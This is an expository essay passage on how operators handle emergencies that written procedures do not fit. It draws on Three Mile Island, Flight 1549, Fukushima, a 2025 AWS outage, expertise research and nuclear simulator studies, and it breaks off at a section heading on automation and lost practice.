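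Even after the accident, the regulator changed its position on what the rule for these pumps should have been. One of its bulletins indicated that the operators should not have stopped all of them. Its investigators later stated that the operators should have stopped them immediately when the pressure fell to 1,200 pounds per square inch. Eytchison suspected that a new analysis by Babcock & Wilcox explained the change. Specialists with months to study the question reversed themselves, so it seems harsh to expect the crew to have known the answer that morning.

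Eytchison examined 15 of the plant's 70 operating, abnormal and emergency procedures, choosing those relevant to the accident. He judged seven adequate, four usable but with significant deficiencies, and four inadequate. The seven adequate procedures were all for normal operation, and none of the four emergency procedures he reviewed was adequate.

Rules that seem to fit can mislead in other industries too. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes a Boeing 737-800 that crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in February 2009. The crew knew that the captain's radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed, but they did not realise that the automatic throttle was using its readings and had reduced the thrust too far. The cockpit display used the same message for two throttle behaviours, one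 of which the crew would have expected at this stage of the approach. The message referred to the other one, so the crew misread a familiar indication, as with the pressuriser gauge. The aircraft stalled and they could not recover it.

### US Airways Flight 1549: a checklist for a higher altitude

On 15 January 2009, Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 climbing out of LaGuardia Airport in New York, flew into a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The airline's handbook had a checklist for the failure of both engines, and the crew turned to it promptly. But Airbus had designed the checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, and the plane never got higher than about 3,060 feet.

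Airbus designed the checklist for high altitude because its aircraft spend far more time there, so it reasoned that a double engine failure was most likely to happen there, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). It had not considered writing one for low altitude. This is sensible if there can be only one checklist, but a crew has less time to work out a response at low altitude. The checklist gave an average descent of 1,600 feet per minute without engines. At that rate, a crew has about twelve and a half minutes from 20,000 feet and less than two from 3,060 feet. Flight 1549 stayed in the air longer, about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, partly because it was still climbing when it hit the birds.

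The A320 normally detects a failure and displays the remedy on a screen. The airline's handbook listed six exceptions, including a double engine failure, for which pilots had to use a printed procedure instead. The first officer had only 37 hours on the A320, but he had just finished his training on it and recognised the exception immediately. He already had the handbook out when the captain called for it 17 seconds after the bird strike.

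He began reading at 15:27:50, 39 seconds after the bird strike. Within 15 seconds he reached a step that required an airspeed of 300 knots, the best speed for restarting the engines by letting the oncoming air turn them. "We don't have that," he said. The aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after hitting the birds. If the engines did not restart, the crew was supposed to wait 30 seconds, switch both off, wait another 30 seconds and switch them on again. The two waits alone would have taken about a third of the time between starting the checklist and landing.

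The checklist had three parts. The FAA's summary of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, reports that the crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in the first part and none in the other two. The NTSB estimated that they completed about a third of the checklist. Nine is a generous count, because one of those steps was reaching 300 knots and another was switching on emergency electrical power if it was not already on, which the crew decided was unnecessary. The first officer also went through the restart one engine at a time, because the left engine still seemed to be producing some power. He was not sure that he had waited the full 30 seconds.

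The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines. This could not have helped, though the crew could not know it, because the engines were still burning fuel and it was damage from birds that prevented them from producing enough thrust. Each engine had taken in at least two birds of about eight pounds, one of them into its core. The certification test required an engine of this size to withstand a single bird of two and a half pounds. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose such damage in an emergency, and noted that no engine on the market was able to diagnose it for them.

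The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, about ten seconds after the bird strike, without waiting for the checklist. This was the eleventh step in the checklist's first part, under a heading for altitudes below 25,000 feet, and the crew never got that far. Had they followed the written order, the unit would not have been running when they reached the river. The NTSB concluded that starting it early secured the electrical supply and kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which includes protection against a stall.

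The captain told the controller he was unable to reach a runway at LaGuardia and, after briefly considering Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, chose the Hudson River. In the investigators' later simulator tests, pilots who turned towards an airport immediately after the bird strike landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs. These pilots knew what was coming, so the investigators added one run with a 35-second delay to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and that run failed. A single run is weak evidence, but if briefed pilots landed successfully only about half the time without any delay, the river looks like the better choice.

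The crew never reached the third part of the checklist, which covered landing on water, and it might not have helped them much. It specified a nose-up attitude of about 11 degrees and as little vertical speed as possible. In the simulator, pilots tried to touch down at a descent angle of half a degree, the figure Airbus had used when it certified the structure. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Flight 1549 had hit the water at 3.4 degrees. The one pilot who succeeded was an Airbus test pilot who used a special technique. When the FAA certified the aircraft for ditching, it checked that the aircraft's systems responded properly to each step, but nobody tested whether pilots could meet the targets.

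An earlier attempt to improve the checklist had made it longer. Crews in previous accidents had found it difficult to jump from one procedure to another, so in 2005 Airbus moved the instructions for ditching into the checklist for double engine failure. It left out the old ditching checklist's step for silencing the ground-proximity alarms. On Flight 1549, those alarms sounded 15 times in the last minute and a half and suppressed the low-speed warning. Over the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above a stall, which contributed to a hard landing. The missing step made no difference on this flight because the crew ran out of time long before that page, but another crew with more height might have needed it.

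Pilots' training was based on the same assumption as the checklist. In the airline's simulator, the engines failed at 25,000 feet and the exercise ended once the crew had restarted one of them, usually between 8,000 and 10,000 feet, so no crew had to land without power. The airline taught ditching only in a classroom, from a checklist written for an aircraft with at least one working engine.

All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries. The NTSB accepted that the crew had chosen the most applicable checklist available, and recommended that manufacturers write one for low altitude. It also cited Swissair flight 111, which caught fire in 1998. That crew's checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete, and the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after they detected the fire. The checklist's writers had again assumed more time than the emergency allowed, although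 altitude was not the problem in that case.

### Fukushima Daiichi: a procedure without instruments

The pilots of Flight 1549 could still see their speed and height. At Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, operators lost their readings as well. On 11 March 2011, a large earthquake and the tsunami that followed knocked out both the alternating-current and direct-current supplies at several reactors. Alternating current runs the large pumps. Direct current comes from batteries and is meant to keep many of the gauges and controls working when the main supply fails. Feary and Roth write that losing both left operators with no ability to monitor or control key cooling functions.

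A written procedure no longer applies when operators cannot get the readings it requires. For example, an operator whose gauge has no power cannot carry out the pressure check in Ginna's leak procedure. The right-hand column, which lists what to do if the expected response does not appear, does not help either, because the operator cannot tell whether the response appeared. The problem is worst for symptom-based procedures, which rely on readings at every branch.

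Embrey and Marshall's rule for a missing reading is to stop and inform the shift engineer, which works when the job can wait. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and somebody has to keep removing that heat. The operators at Fukushima therefore could not stop, and nobody they could ask had more information than they did.

According to Feary and Roth, the staff at Fukushima fell back on knowledge-based reasoning and made up a plan as they went. They used car batteries to power sensors, to get some information about the reactors, and controllers, to try to restore the safety systems. The captain of Flight 1549 had improvised by performing a written step early, but the Fukushima staff first had to rebuild their means of finding out which steps made sense.

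Restoring an instrument's power with a battery does not guarantee that its reading is correct. Engineers later established that the water-level gauge on Unit 1 had read too high after the staff restored its power, because the accident had disturbed the column of water it used as a reference. Feary and Roth include misleading readings among the difficulties that accident planners should take more seriously.

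They present the episode as an example of people's ability to adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Using car batteries was certainly ingenious, but three reactors still melted down. Their account is one paragraph in a paper on risk assessment and relies on an interim report by the official investigation. It is good evidence that the procedures no longer covered the situation and that the staff improvised, but it does not show how much harm the improvisation prevented.

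### Amazon Web Services: no procedure at all

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in one of its automated systems disabled a database service in northern Virginia, and the effects lasted until the following afternoon. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, AWS's own detailed account, contains more about the machines than about the people who repaired them.

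The fault was in the handling of DNS, the Domain Name System, which programs use to look up the numerical addresses of machines that provide a service. The database, DynamoDB, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which AWS must update constantly as machines join, fail or fill up. This is too much work to do by hand, so a program called the Planner draws up plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out the plans. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

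Just before midnight, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it, but met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked one up and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached the main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
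4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. One of them was the plan that the delayed Enactor had just put into effect.

This deletion removed every address for the main entry point to the database. From 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs that looked up the name got nothing back and could not connect.

The automation could not repair the damage because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply a new plan. AWS does not explain why, but an Enactor replaces the current plan with a newer one, and there was no longer a current plan to replace. Running three Enactors protected the service against the loss of one machine or location, but not against this failure, because all three ran the same logic and depended on the same records. The engineers had to correct the records by hand.

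They identified the DNS fault by 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after it began. By 1:15 they had made temporary repairs that brought back some of their internal tools, which the outage had also disabled. They restored all the DNS information at 2:25 AM.

A second system then failed, which prolonged the outage. AWS runs its customers' virtual machines on many physical servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps track of these servers by holding a lease on each one, which it renews with a check every few minutes. The checks depend on the database, so the leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease.

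When the database came back, the manager tried to renew the leases on all these servers at once. There were so many that its attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The arithmetic is simple. If N requests are waiting and the manager handles r of them per minute, the last one waits about

N ÷ r minutes

and if this is longer than the time limit on a request, some requests expire before the manager completes them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 servers are waiting, the manager handles 1,000 a minute, and a request expires after five minutes. It can deal with the first 5,000 in time. The other 15,000 expire, and if the manager keeps working through expired requests while new attempts join the queue, it can stay busy indefinitely and get almost nothing done. Engineers call this congestive collapse. The original fault had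 gone, but the backlog now sustained itself.

AWS wrote that its engineers had "no established operational recovery procedure" for the collapse of the leasing system. It did not say whether one existed for the DNS fault. The engineers tried several remedies, working carefully to avoid making matters worse. At 4:14 AM, nearly two hours after the DNS repair, they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, so new requests could finish before they expired. By 5:28 AM the manager held leases on all the servers in the region.

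Limiting the load and restarting the machines are standard responses to an overloaded computer system, and the engineers surely knew both. But they lacked a tested instruction for this system in this state, including which machines to restart and how much work to hold back. AWS does not describe the remedies that failed, so it is unclear whether the engineers reasoned their way to the one that worked or found it by elimination.

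The recovery caused further trouble. New virtual machines could start again, but many could not yet communicate because another system had a backlog of network settings to send out. Automatic health checks then tested load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, before the settings had arrived. The checks removed healthy equipment from service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 AM by switching off the automatic response to failed checks. AWS declared the event over at 2:20 PM, nearly twelve hours after repairing the original fault.

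Automation can also fail when a familiar signal doesn't have its usual meaning, as happened in one of the smaller failures. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass a system that looks up account details if that system failed to respond properly. The designers had not planned for a lookup that returned wrong information, so when the system responded with invalid answers during the outage, the site blocked legitimate customers from creating or viewing support cases.

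### How operators could tell

Operators can detect a misfit more easily when they can see that a condition in the procedure is false. At Fukushima, operators could tell from the blank gauges that the written steps were useless, but not what to do instead. On Flight 1549, the first officer needed only to compare the required 300 knots with the speed on his display.

The AWS engineers had a different kind of clue. They had repaired the database, but customers still could not start new machines. When a remedy that should work fails, that is strong evidence that something else is wrong. The error message was less helpful. Many requests failed with a warning of "insufficient capacity," although the region had plenty of servers, because AWS could not use those without leases. The engineers had no procedure to follow, which was at least better than a standing rule to add servers whenever that message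 appeared. Following such a rule might have added to the manager's workload.

At Three Mile Island, no step failed. The water level in the pressuriser was high, and the crew did what the rule about that level implied. To them, this looked the same as using the rule correctly. The rule was valid only if a full pressuriser meant a full system, but the page gave just a limit in inches and no way to check that assumption. To find the mistake, the crew would have had to set the level aside and ask why the pressure was falling at the same time. An operator later testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the backup valve, but also that the crew had simply run out of other ideas.

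It would be unfair to compare the delays in these cases directly, because the pilots had only three and a half minutes to notice the problem, while a reactor accident can develop over hours. Flight 1549 offers a better comparison, because the same two pilots, using the same checklist, met both a visible misfit and a hidden one. They saw in seconds that they could not reach the speed for a restart. They never learned that the engines could not be restarted, because an engine that fails to relight looks much the same whether it has gone out or has broken inside. They kept trying to restart them until less than a minute before they hit the water.

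Even when operators can see that two instructions conflict, they may not know which to drop. Feary and Roth describe the collision of two aircraft near Überlingen in Germany in July 2002. One crew received an instruction from their automatic collision-avoidance system and, almost immediately, a different one from an air traffic controller. They followed the controller, whose instruction was wrong. The procedures for such a conflict were ambiguous. Studies ten years later found that crews might still follow a controller instead of the system, sometimes with good reason.

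These cases complicate the idea that intuition takes over when a procedure runs out. At Three Mile Island, the crew's error was to quickly interpret a high level as too much water, and they made it before anyone had noticed a gap in the procedure. On Flight 1549, the captain quickly decided to start the auxiliary power unit, a step that the checklist would have brought too late. Both were fast judgements by trained people, and nobody present could have told the good one from the bad one by speed alone.

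## How operators decide when the procedure gives no answer

The captain of Flight 1549 started the auxiliary power unit too quickly to have compared many alternatives. Most people would call that intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein developed a more detailed account of how experienced people make such decisions, starting with interviews of firefighters.

### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described one unusual fire, most often from the past year, that had called for expertise. After hearing the full account, the interviewers went back over it and identified points where the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 such points across the interviews. For each one, they asked what options the officer had considered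 and the reasons for the choice.

The researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to compare only two options. They found any comparison of options at fewer than 12 percent of the decision points. At more than 80 percent, the commander had recognised the situation as typical of a certain kind and had taken the action that usually goes with it. Klein and his colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. It runs as follows:

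1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar kind.
2. A plausible course of action comes to mind along with it.
3. The commander imagines carrying it out in this particular building, to see whether it would work.
4. If it would, the commander gives the order. If there is a flaw, the commander tries to fix the plan, and if that is too hard, goes on to the next most plausible option and imagines that one.

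The commander takes the first option that will do, without looking for the best one. This saves much time but works only if the first option is usually good. According to Gary Klein, the model's most critical claim is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option as the first one they consider.

Only the first two steps are intuition in the ordinary sense. They depend on a large store of familiar patterns. Herbert Simon and a colleague estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 of them. The third step is slower and more deliberate. To imagine how a fire will respond to a hose in the stairwell, a commander must know something about how fire spreads through a building. So even where the model fits best, experts check their intuitions against what they know about how things work.

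The interviews were limited by their reliance on memory. The officers also rarely thought of themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers had to infer what the alternatives had been. To avoid leading the officers towards the answer the researchers wanted, the interviewers asked first about comparison and deliberation, and turned to other explanations only when they found neither. The study also describes how commanders decided without assessing how well they did so.

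Commanders saw a surprising amount that was typical in fires chosen for being unusual, presumably because even an unusual fire consists largely of familiar problems, such as a roof that may collapse or a need for more crews. Control room emergencies are probably similar, so an operator with no procedure for the whole event may still recognise many parts of it.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement turned out to be wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling certain. Klein had seen intuition succeed. In one study in his tradition, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous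 infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not explain how at first, but researchers who went through particular cases with them found a range of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the reverse of the signs in adults.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) holds that an intuitive judgement is likely to be good if the environment is predictable enough to learn from and the person has learned it through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Maital (2009) quotes Kahneman and Klein as calling a regular, or "high validity", environment a necessary condition. Such an environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where good play improves a player's chances even though any hand can lose. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly hold that experience produces expertise only when the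 task is predictable and the feedback is immediate and accurate.

The nurses met both conditions, because infections have early signs and a blood test soon showed whether a nurse had been right. The army assessor met neither very well, yet felt as sure as the nurses did. Kahneman and Klein conclude that a person's confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

A truly new emergency only partly meets the first condition, a regular environment. The physics of a reactor is regular, because water at a given pressure boils at the same temperature in an accident as on any other day. But operators learn from instrument readings, and the meaning of a reading can change, as it did for the pressuriser level at Three Mile Island. The second condition, practice with feedback, is even harder to meet, because nobody can have practised an event that has never happened. Simulators give quick feedback,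 but only on accidents that an instructor has thought of.

An operator in this position may still feel strongly that they recognise the situation, but they cannot tell from the feeling alone whether it comes from experience like the nurses' or like the army assessor's. They therefore have good reason to check it by working out what the plant is doing, which Rasmussen called knowledge-based behaviour. Whether crews do this under pressure, and how well, is a question for experiments.

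### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

The most detailed evidence comes from *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the American nuclear regulator. The researchers ran four scenarios on the training simulators of two nuclear plants, with up to 11 crews at each plant, most of them with four or five people. After dropping the runs that went wrong, they had 38 cases. They filmed the crews and searched the recordings for actions the current step had not called for, such as checking an extra gauge or getting out a diagram.

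Two scenarios involved a leak from the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit into the residual heat removal system, a low-pressure system that cools the reactor after shutdown. This kind of leak is dangerous because the low-pressure pipes run outside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and may burst. In the other two scenarios, the steam generators lost their water supply. In response, the crew had to open and close a relief valve on the pressuriser, but the valve kept leaking although the panel showed it as closed.

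| Scenario | What the procedures missed | How many crews worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Leak into the low-pressure system, first plant** | One step had crews identify and isolate the leak, but gave no method | 8 of 11 traced all the symptoms to a single leak |
| **The same leak, second plant, with a further leak into the cooling water** | Instructions for the first leak existed, but 8 of 9 crews had no written route to them; the emergency procedures did not cover the second leak | All 9 found the problem in the low-pressure system; 5 traced the second leak to its source, one of them with an instructor's help |
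| **Loss of water to the steam generators, first plant** | Nothing on the leaking relief valve | 5 of 8 identified a leak from the top of the pressuriser |
| **Loss of water, later restored, second plant** | Nothing on the leaking valve; some later steps would have undone the recovery | 5 of the 7 crews that had the leak suspected the valve |

In the first scenario, the earliest direct clue was a pressure alarm in the low-pressure system. It sounded shortly before the reactor shut down, which set off many other alarms. Five crews noticed the alarm, checked that system's gauges and saw that something was wrong. Six crews missed it, and five of these also missed the abnormal gauge readings. Four of the six found the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker elsewhere in the plant, phoned in a strong hint.

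The last two crews got no such call. Their only clue was that a tank that collects water from relief valves had overfilled and burst. One crew never located the leak. The other spread out the plant diagrams to work out where the water could have come from. They suspected the seals on the main pumps, checked that closing the seal valves would do no harm, and closed them. Reactor pressure kept falling, so they dropped that idea. The supervisor then asked what the alarm printer had recorded before the shutdown, and they found the alarm they had missed 40 minutes earlier. Within a couple of minutes, a crew member suggested that water was leaking backwards through a set of check valves.

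The crew made a guess, tested it, gave it up and looked for more evidence, so it would be odd to call this intuition. Recognition no doubt helped, since thinking of pump seals takes experience. But the crew recovered from a wrong first guess because they tested it.

At the second plant, the researchers suppressed the alarm. Five of the nine crews still realised early on that they did not have an ordinary leak inside the containment. Reactor pressure was dropping so fast that such a leak should have made the containment air much more humid, and it had not. To notice a missing symptom, an operator has to have worked out what should be there, but this could also be described as a trained eye for what a normal leak looks like, so it isn't clearly either recognition or reasoning.

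Crews also had to reason about the procedures themselves. One crew at the second plant got stuck in a loop. The leak procedure sent them to a second procedure because pressure was rising slightly. The second procedure had them turn off pumps, so pressure fell, which sent them back to the start of the first, where they turned the pumps on again. The pumps could just about keep up with the leak, so this could have gone on indefinitely. The crew's technical advisor saw that they needed to start cooling the plant down. The advisor also saw that if they left the pumps off, pressure would be falling when they next reached the step that kept diverting them, and they would continue to the cooldown instructions. A specialist in these procedures later told the researchers that it would have been better to turn the pumps on as instructed and ignore the diversion the second time, though that would also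 have meant departing from the text.

### How the crews differed

Five of the 11 crews in the first scenario began with a rather implausible explanation. Three of them later replaced it with a better one, and in all three the better idea came from somebody other than the person who had proposed the first. The numbers are very small, but they fit an earlier argument by other researchers that a newcomer is more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis than the person who made it. If so, it matters a good deal that operators work in crews and talk to each other, a factor that models of individual intuition barely address.

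In the two scenarios with a leak into the low-pressure system, crews also differed in how they split the work. Some divided into two groups, one to look for the leak and one to continue the procedure, while others alternated between the two tasks. The six crews that divided reached the cooldown procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for the ten that alternated. Crews chose their own way of working, so the faster ones may simply have been better crews.

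The hardest judgement came in the scenarios with the leaking relief valve. The crews were cooling the plant rapidly, which makes the water shrink, so pressure and level in the pressuriser were bound to fall. A leak also makes them fall. Crews had to decide whether the drop was larger than the cooling could explain, while they kept starting pumps and heaters that also affected pressure and level. They had little experience of cooling a plant in this way.

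At the second plant, seven crews reached a step that called for emergency injection because pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. All seven skipped it because they judged that their own cooling had caused the drop. Injection might well have made them lose the water supply they had just restored. Five crews were right, but the other two were wrong because they had a leaking valve. One of these two started injection later, when a different written criterion was met, and the other had not started it by the end of the exercise. Some crews had checked carefully for other signs of a leak before skipping the step. Reasoning from an understanding of the plant can go wrong in much the same way as intuition if the first cause that explains the readings is not the only one.

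Crews could also be too reluctant to use their judgement. At the first plant, a written caution allowed them to start emergency injection by hand "if conditions degrade". Conditions plainly did degrade, and six of the eight crews discussed injection during the exercise, but four of those six decided against it because they could find no step that called for it. Most crews later told the instructors they had thought the caution referred to a definite limit, which they had to wait for. Waiting was defensible, since injection could delay the return of water to the steam generators, but few crews showed signs of weighing that delay against the benefits of injection.

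Roth and colleagues put the share of crews that had trouble at about 10 percent, on the basis that at least one crew in each scenario failed to find the source of the problem. That figure looks too low, since by their own tables three of the eight crews in the third scenario never identified the leak. They also judged that any crew following the procedures by rote would eventually have reached instructions that prevented severe core damage, though only after the plant's condition had worsened considerably. Good reasoning therefore saved time and preserved safety margin in these exercises, but it probably wasn't needed to prevent a meltdown.

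They also considered whether better procedures would have removed the need for crews to decide for themselves. The step that told crews to find a leak without saying how would be easy to expand. Cases like the one at the second plant are much harder to fix, because the procedure's writer would have to predict the order of events as well as the events themselves. The instructions existed there, but for most crews the symptom that led to them appeared only after the crew had passed the relevant step.

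Simulator studies are limited because someone has invented the fault and knows the solution. The crews had also been told that they were taking part in research on challenging emergencies. Knowing that there was a solution and that the emergency would be challenging probably made them readier to look for something odd than they would be on a quiet night shift. The first scenario also shows how artificial a "correct" answer can be. The researchers had intended the leak to come through a pair of isolation valves. The instructors thought that leaking check valves would explain the evidence at least as well, and in several runs the instructors stopped the simulated leak when the crew acted on that theory. The researchers ended up accepting both answers, although only one would have stopped the leak in a real plant.

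### The Halden studies

Some of the same questions came up again at Halden in Norway, where a research laboratory has a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, reviewed three studies carried out there:

| Study | Crews | Scenarios | Main result on decisions outside the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **International comparison of methods for predicting human error** | 14 Swedish | 4 | In one difficult scenario, 9 crews went to the right procedure without meeting the written condition for it |
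| **American crews** | 5, from three plants | 3 | Crews varied widely, and the strictest had more trouble |
| **Count of all such decisions** | 6 Swedish | 4 | About 60 percent had good consequences for the plant |

The difficult scenario in the first study was based on a real event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in March 1993. A tube had burst in a steam generator, which normally sets off radiation alarms. Twice, the crew reached the step that checks for those alarms while the alarms were silent. Their training had discouraged them from repeating steps. They still realised what had happened, and moved to a different procedure that would deal with the loss of coolant and give them another chance at the diagnosis. By then the monitors were showing the rupture. The crew used the procedures to act on and confirm a diagnosis they had already worked out themselves.

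In the Halden version, most crews that acted on their own judgement completed the task in time, and most that followed the procedure literally did not. Many people in the industry attributed this to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures. The second study therefore used American crews, who have a reputation for following procedures strictly.

Crews facing the same situation can differ widely in how much they do without an instruction. In a scenario with a leak that no written action could stop, Massaiu lists 13 things that crews did or discussed on their own initiative, such as sending somebody to look or trying a valve again. Three crews did or discussed 11 or 12 of them, while the other two did or discussed three and one. One of these two crews came from the same plant as two of the first three, so plant policy cannot fully explain the difference.

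The two cautious crews also did worse in a scenario where the steam generators lost their water. They relied on emergency injection for 137 and 118 minutes, compared with 57 to 96 for the other three, and only they cooled the reactor enough to threaten the vessel. Strict crews were no quicker at the main tasks either. In another exercise, plant staff telephoned to ask the control room to open some valves for a radiation sample. One crew waited for the written condition for opening them, forgot about it, and lost a chance to correct its diagnosis.

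The study is weak evidence that strictness causes poor performance. It covered only five crews, and the researchers had designed the scenarios so that following the procedures literally would cause problems. Different scenarios might have favoured the strict crews. Massaiu also notes that less proficient crews tend to fall back on following procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. In that case the strictness would be partly a result of the difficulty.

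The third study is the most useful because it counted everything. It covered every deliberate action that the current step had not called for, whether it helped or not, and excluded slips. About 60 percent had good consequences. Massaiu does not say how many of the rest did harm and how many made no difference. If we assume the worst, that all of them did harm, then decisions of this kind pay off overall when

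0.6 × B > 0.4 × H

where B is the average benefit of a good decision and H the average harm of a bad one. That works out as H being less than one and a half times B. For an extra look at a gauge, the condition is easily met. For switching off a safety system, it may well not be. A success rate on its own therefore can't settle how much freedom operators should have.

The researchers traced the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and to unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in various accidents, including the physics of heat and steam. Crews that performed better overall made a larger share of good decisions, though they did not make more decisions of their own. Massaiu suggests that training may be part of the cause, since it concentrates on carrying out procedures correctly for the first hour or so. After that, the instructions become less detailed and crews have to work out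 more for themselves.

This fits what Kahneman and Klein would predict, because operators get plenty of practice with feedback in the first hour of a standard accident and very little in the fourth hour of a strange one. It also suggests that describing the problem as one of "intuition" leads to the wrong remedy. If operators decide badly because they don't know how steam behaves, they need to learn that rather than drill more on familiar accidents, which might help if the cause were poor instincts.

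Massaiu (2018), in *Naturalistic decision making in process control*, argues that well-known models such as Klein's do not transfer easily to control rooms, because operators there decide as a crew and work through written procedures. He instead describes three states of mind. In "narrowing", operators attend only to what the current step mentions. In a "holistic view", they read each step in light of what the whole plant is doing. Crews need both, but people can lose their place or skip a line when moving between them. The dangerous state is "persistent narrowing", in which a crew starts to discuss a problem that the procedure does not cover, makes no progress, and goes back to reading out steps.

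Researchers tested this model on 74 critical decisions by four crews dealing with burst steam generator tubes. Almost every time a crew moved to the wrong procedure, the written guidance was loose and the crew was in persistent narrowing. This is suggestive, but the researchers had picked the four crews with the most difficulties, and they classified the decisions afterwards. Knowing that a crew had moved to the wrong procedure may have made it easier to see narrow thinking just before the mistake.

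### Vandellos and Forsmark

Real emergencies have no answer known in advance, though accounts of them have their own problems. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes two such emergencies from the nuclear industry.

On the evening of 19 October 1989, vibrations tore apart the lubricating-oil pipes of a turbine at Vandellos 1, a gas-cooled reactor in Spain. The oil caught fire, and hydrogen leaking from the damaged generator exploded. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel still needed cooling. The fire destroyed electrical cables and melted the pipes that carried compressed air to the valves. Sea water from the turbine's cooling system flooded the reactor building through an open door. At the worst point, the coolant gas was within 5°C of a temperature at which all cooling could have been lost.

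The operators concentrated on keeping the two remaining circulation fans running. The valves no longer worked automatically, but each had a handwheel, so staff could still adjust them. By the next day, the operators had restored the heat removal system.

At Forsmark 1 in Sweden, on 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard sent a surge through the electrical system that knocked out several backup power units. As a result, two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to start automatically. The control room lost many of its readings, and the operators could not see whether the control rods had gone in. After 22 minutes they connected the two generators by hand, which restored the instruments and let them confirm the position of the rods and continue the shutdown.

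Two of the four diesels failed to start. The operators restored the lost safety margin and got back the information they needed to know how much danger they were in. An investigation concluded that the core would most likely have melted if all four electrical subsystems had lost power and nobody had stepped in within eight hours. Because only two of the diesels had failed, this finding does not show that the operators prevented a meltdown.

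Lackman and Söderlund see these events as examples of the human ability for "intuitive and creative thinking". Their accounts give little support for the "intuitive" part, because they list what the operators did and include almost nothing about how they decided to do it. Twenty-two minutes leaves time for deliberate reasoning, and an operator who has lost electrical power needs little intuition to see that it should be restored. International guidance for nuclear plants, as Lackman and Söderlund summarise it, calls for automatic safety systems that can handle foreseen events for the first 30 minutes, partly so that operators do not jump to conclusions.

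Lackman and Söderlund also make a fair complaint about the evidence: when an operator corrects a problem early, there is no incident to report. Experienced staff told them many stories of such rescues. But their own choice of cases is biased too, because they picked Vandellos and Forsmark knowing that the operators' actions had helped. Once an event is serious enough to be written up, its outcome tends to affect the description, so an improvised action is called skill if it works and human error if it fails. The two crews that skipped the injection step with a leaking valve had reasoned much as the other five did, but in a real plant their write-up would have been very different. Lackman and Söderlund propose that researchers observe ordinary work in control rooms, where they would see small interventions before anyone knew the outcome, as well as mistakes that would otherwise go unreported.

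## How automation reduces the practice that judgement needs

At Halden, crews made many of their bad decisions because they did not know how a plant behaves in unusual accidents. Operators learn some of this in classrooms and simulators, and they used to learn much of the rest by handling problems at work. Automation now handles many of those problems.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew handles two abnormal events a year until a new control system takes over 95 percent of them. The crew is left with

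2 × 0.05 = 0.1 events a year

or one every ten years. An operator who would have handled 60 events in a thirty-year career now handles three. If events arrive at random, the chance of meeting none in five years is about 61 percent, so an operator with five years' experience has probably never handled one.

Those three events are also likely to be unusual, since engineers tend to automate the events they understand best. Crews used to handle plenty of ordinary events before they faced an unusual one, so they knew what a pump trip looks like and how fast the pressure falls afterwards.

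The example overstates the loss in some ways. The crew can watch the automation handle the other 19 events in each decade, and may learn from them. If the plant has five crews, one crew or another handles an event about every two years and can tell the others about it. Simulator training can also replace some of the practice.

Lack of practice weakens judgement in several ways and at different speeds. Manual skill fades over months or years, and unused knowledge becomes harder to recall. Even an expert operator in full practice can lose track of what the system is doing within minutes. The slowest effect is on newcomers, who never get the easy cases their seniors learned from. A company may not notice this until the seniors retire.

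### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

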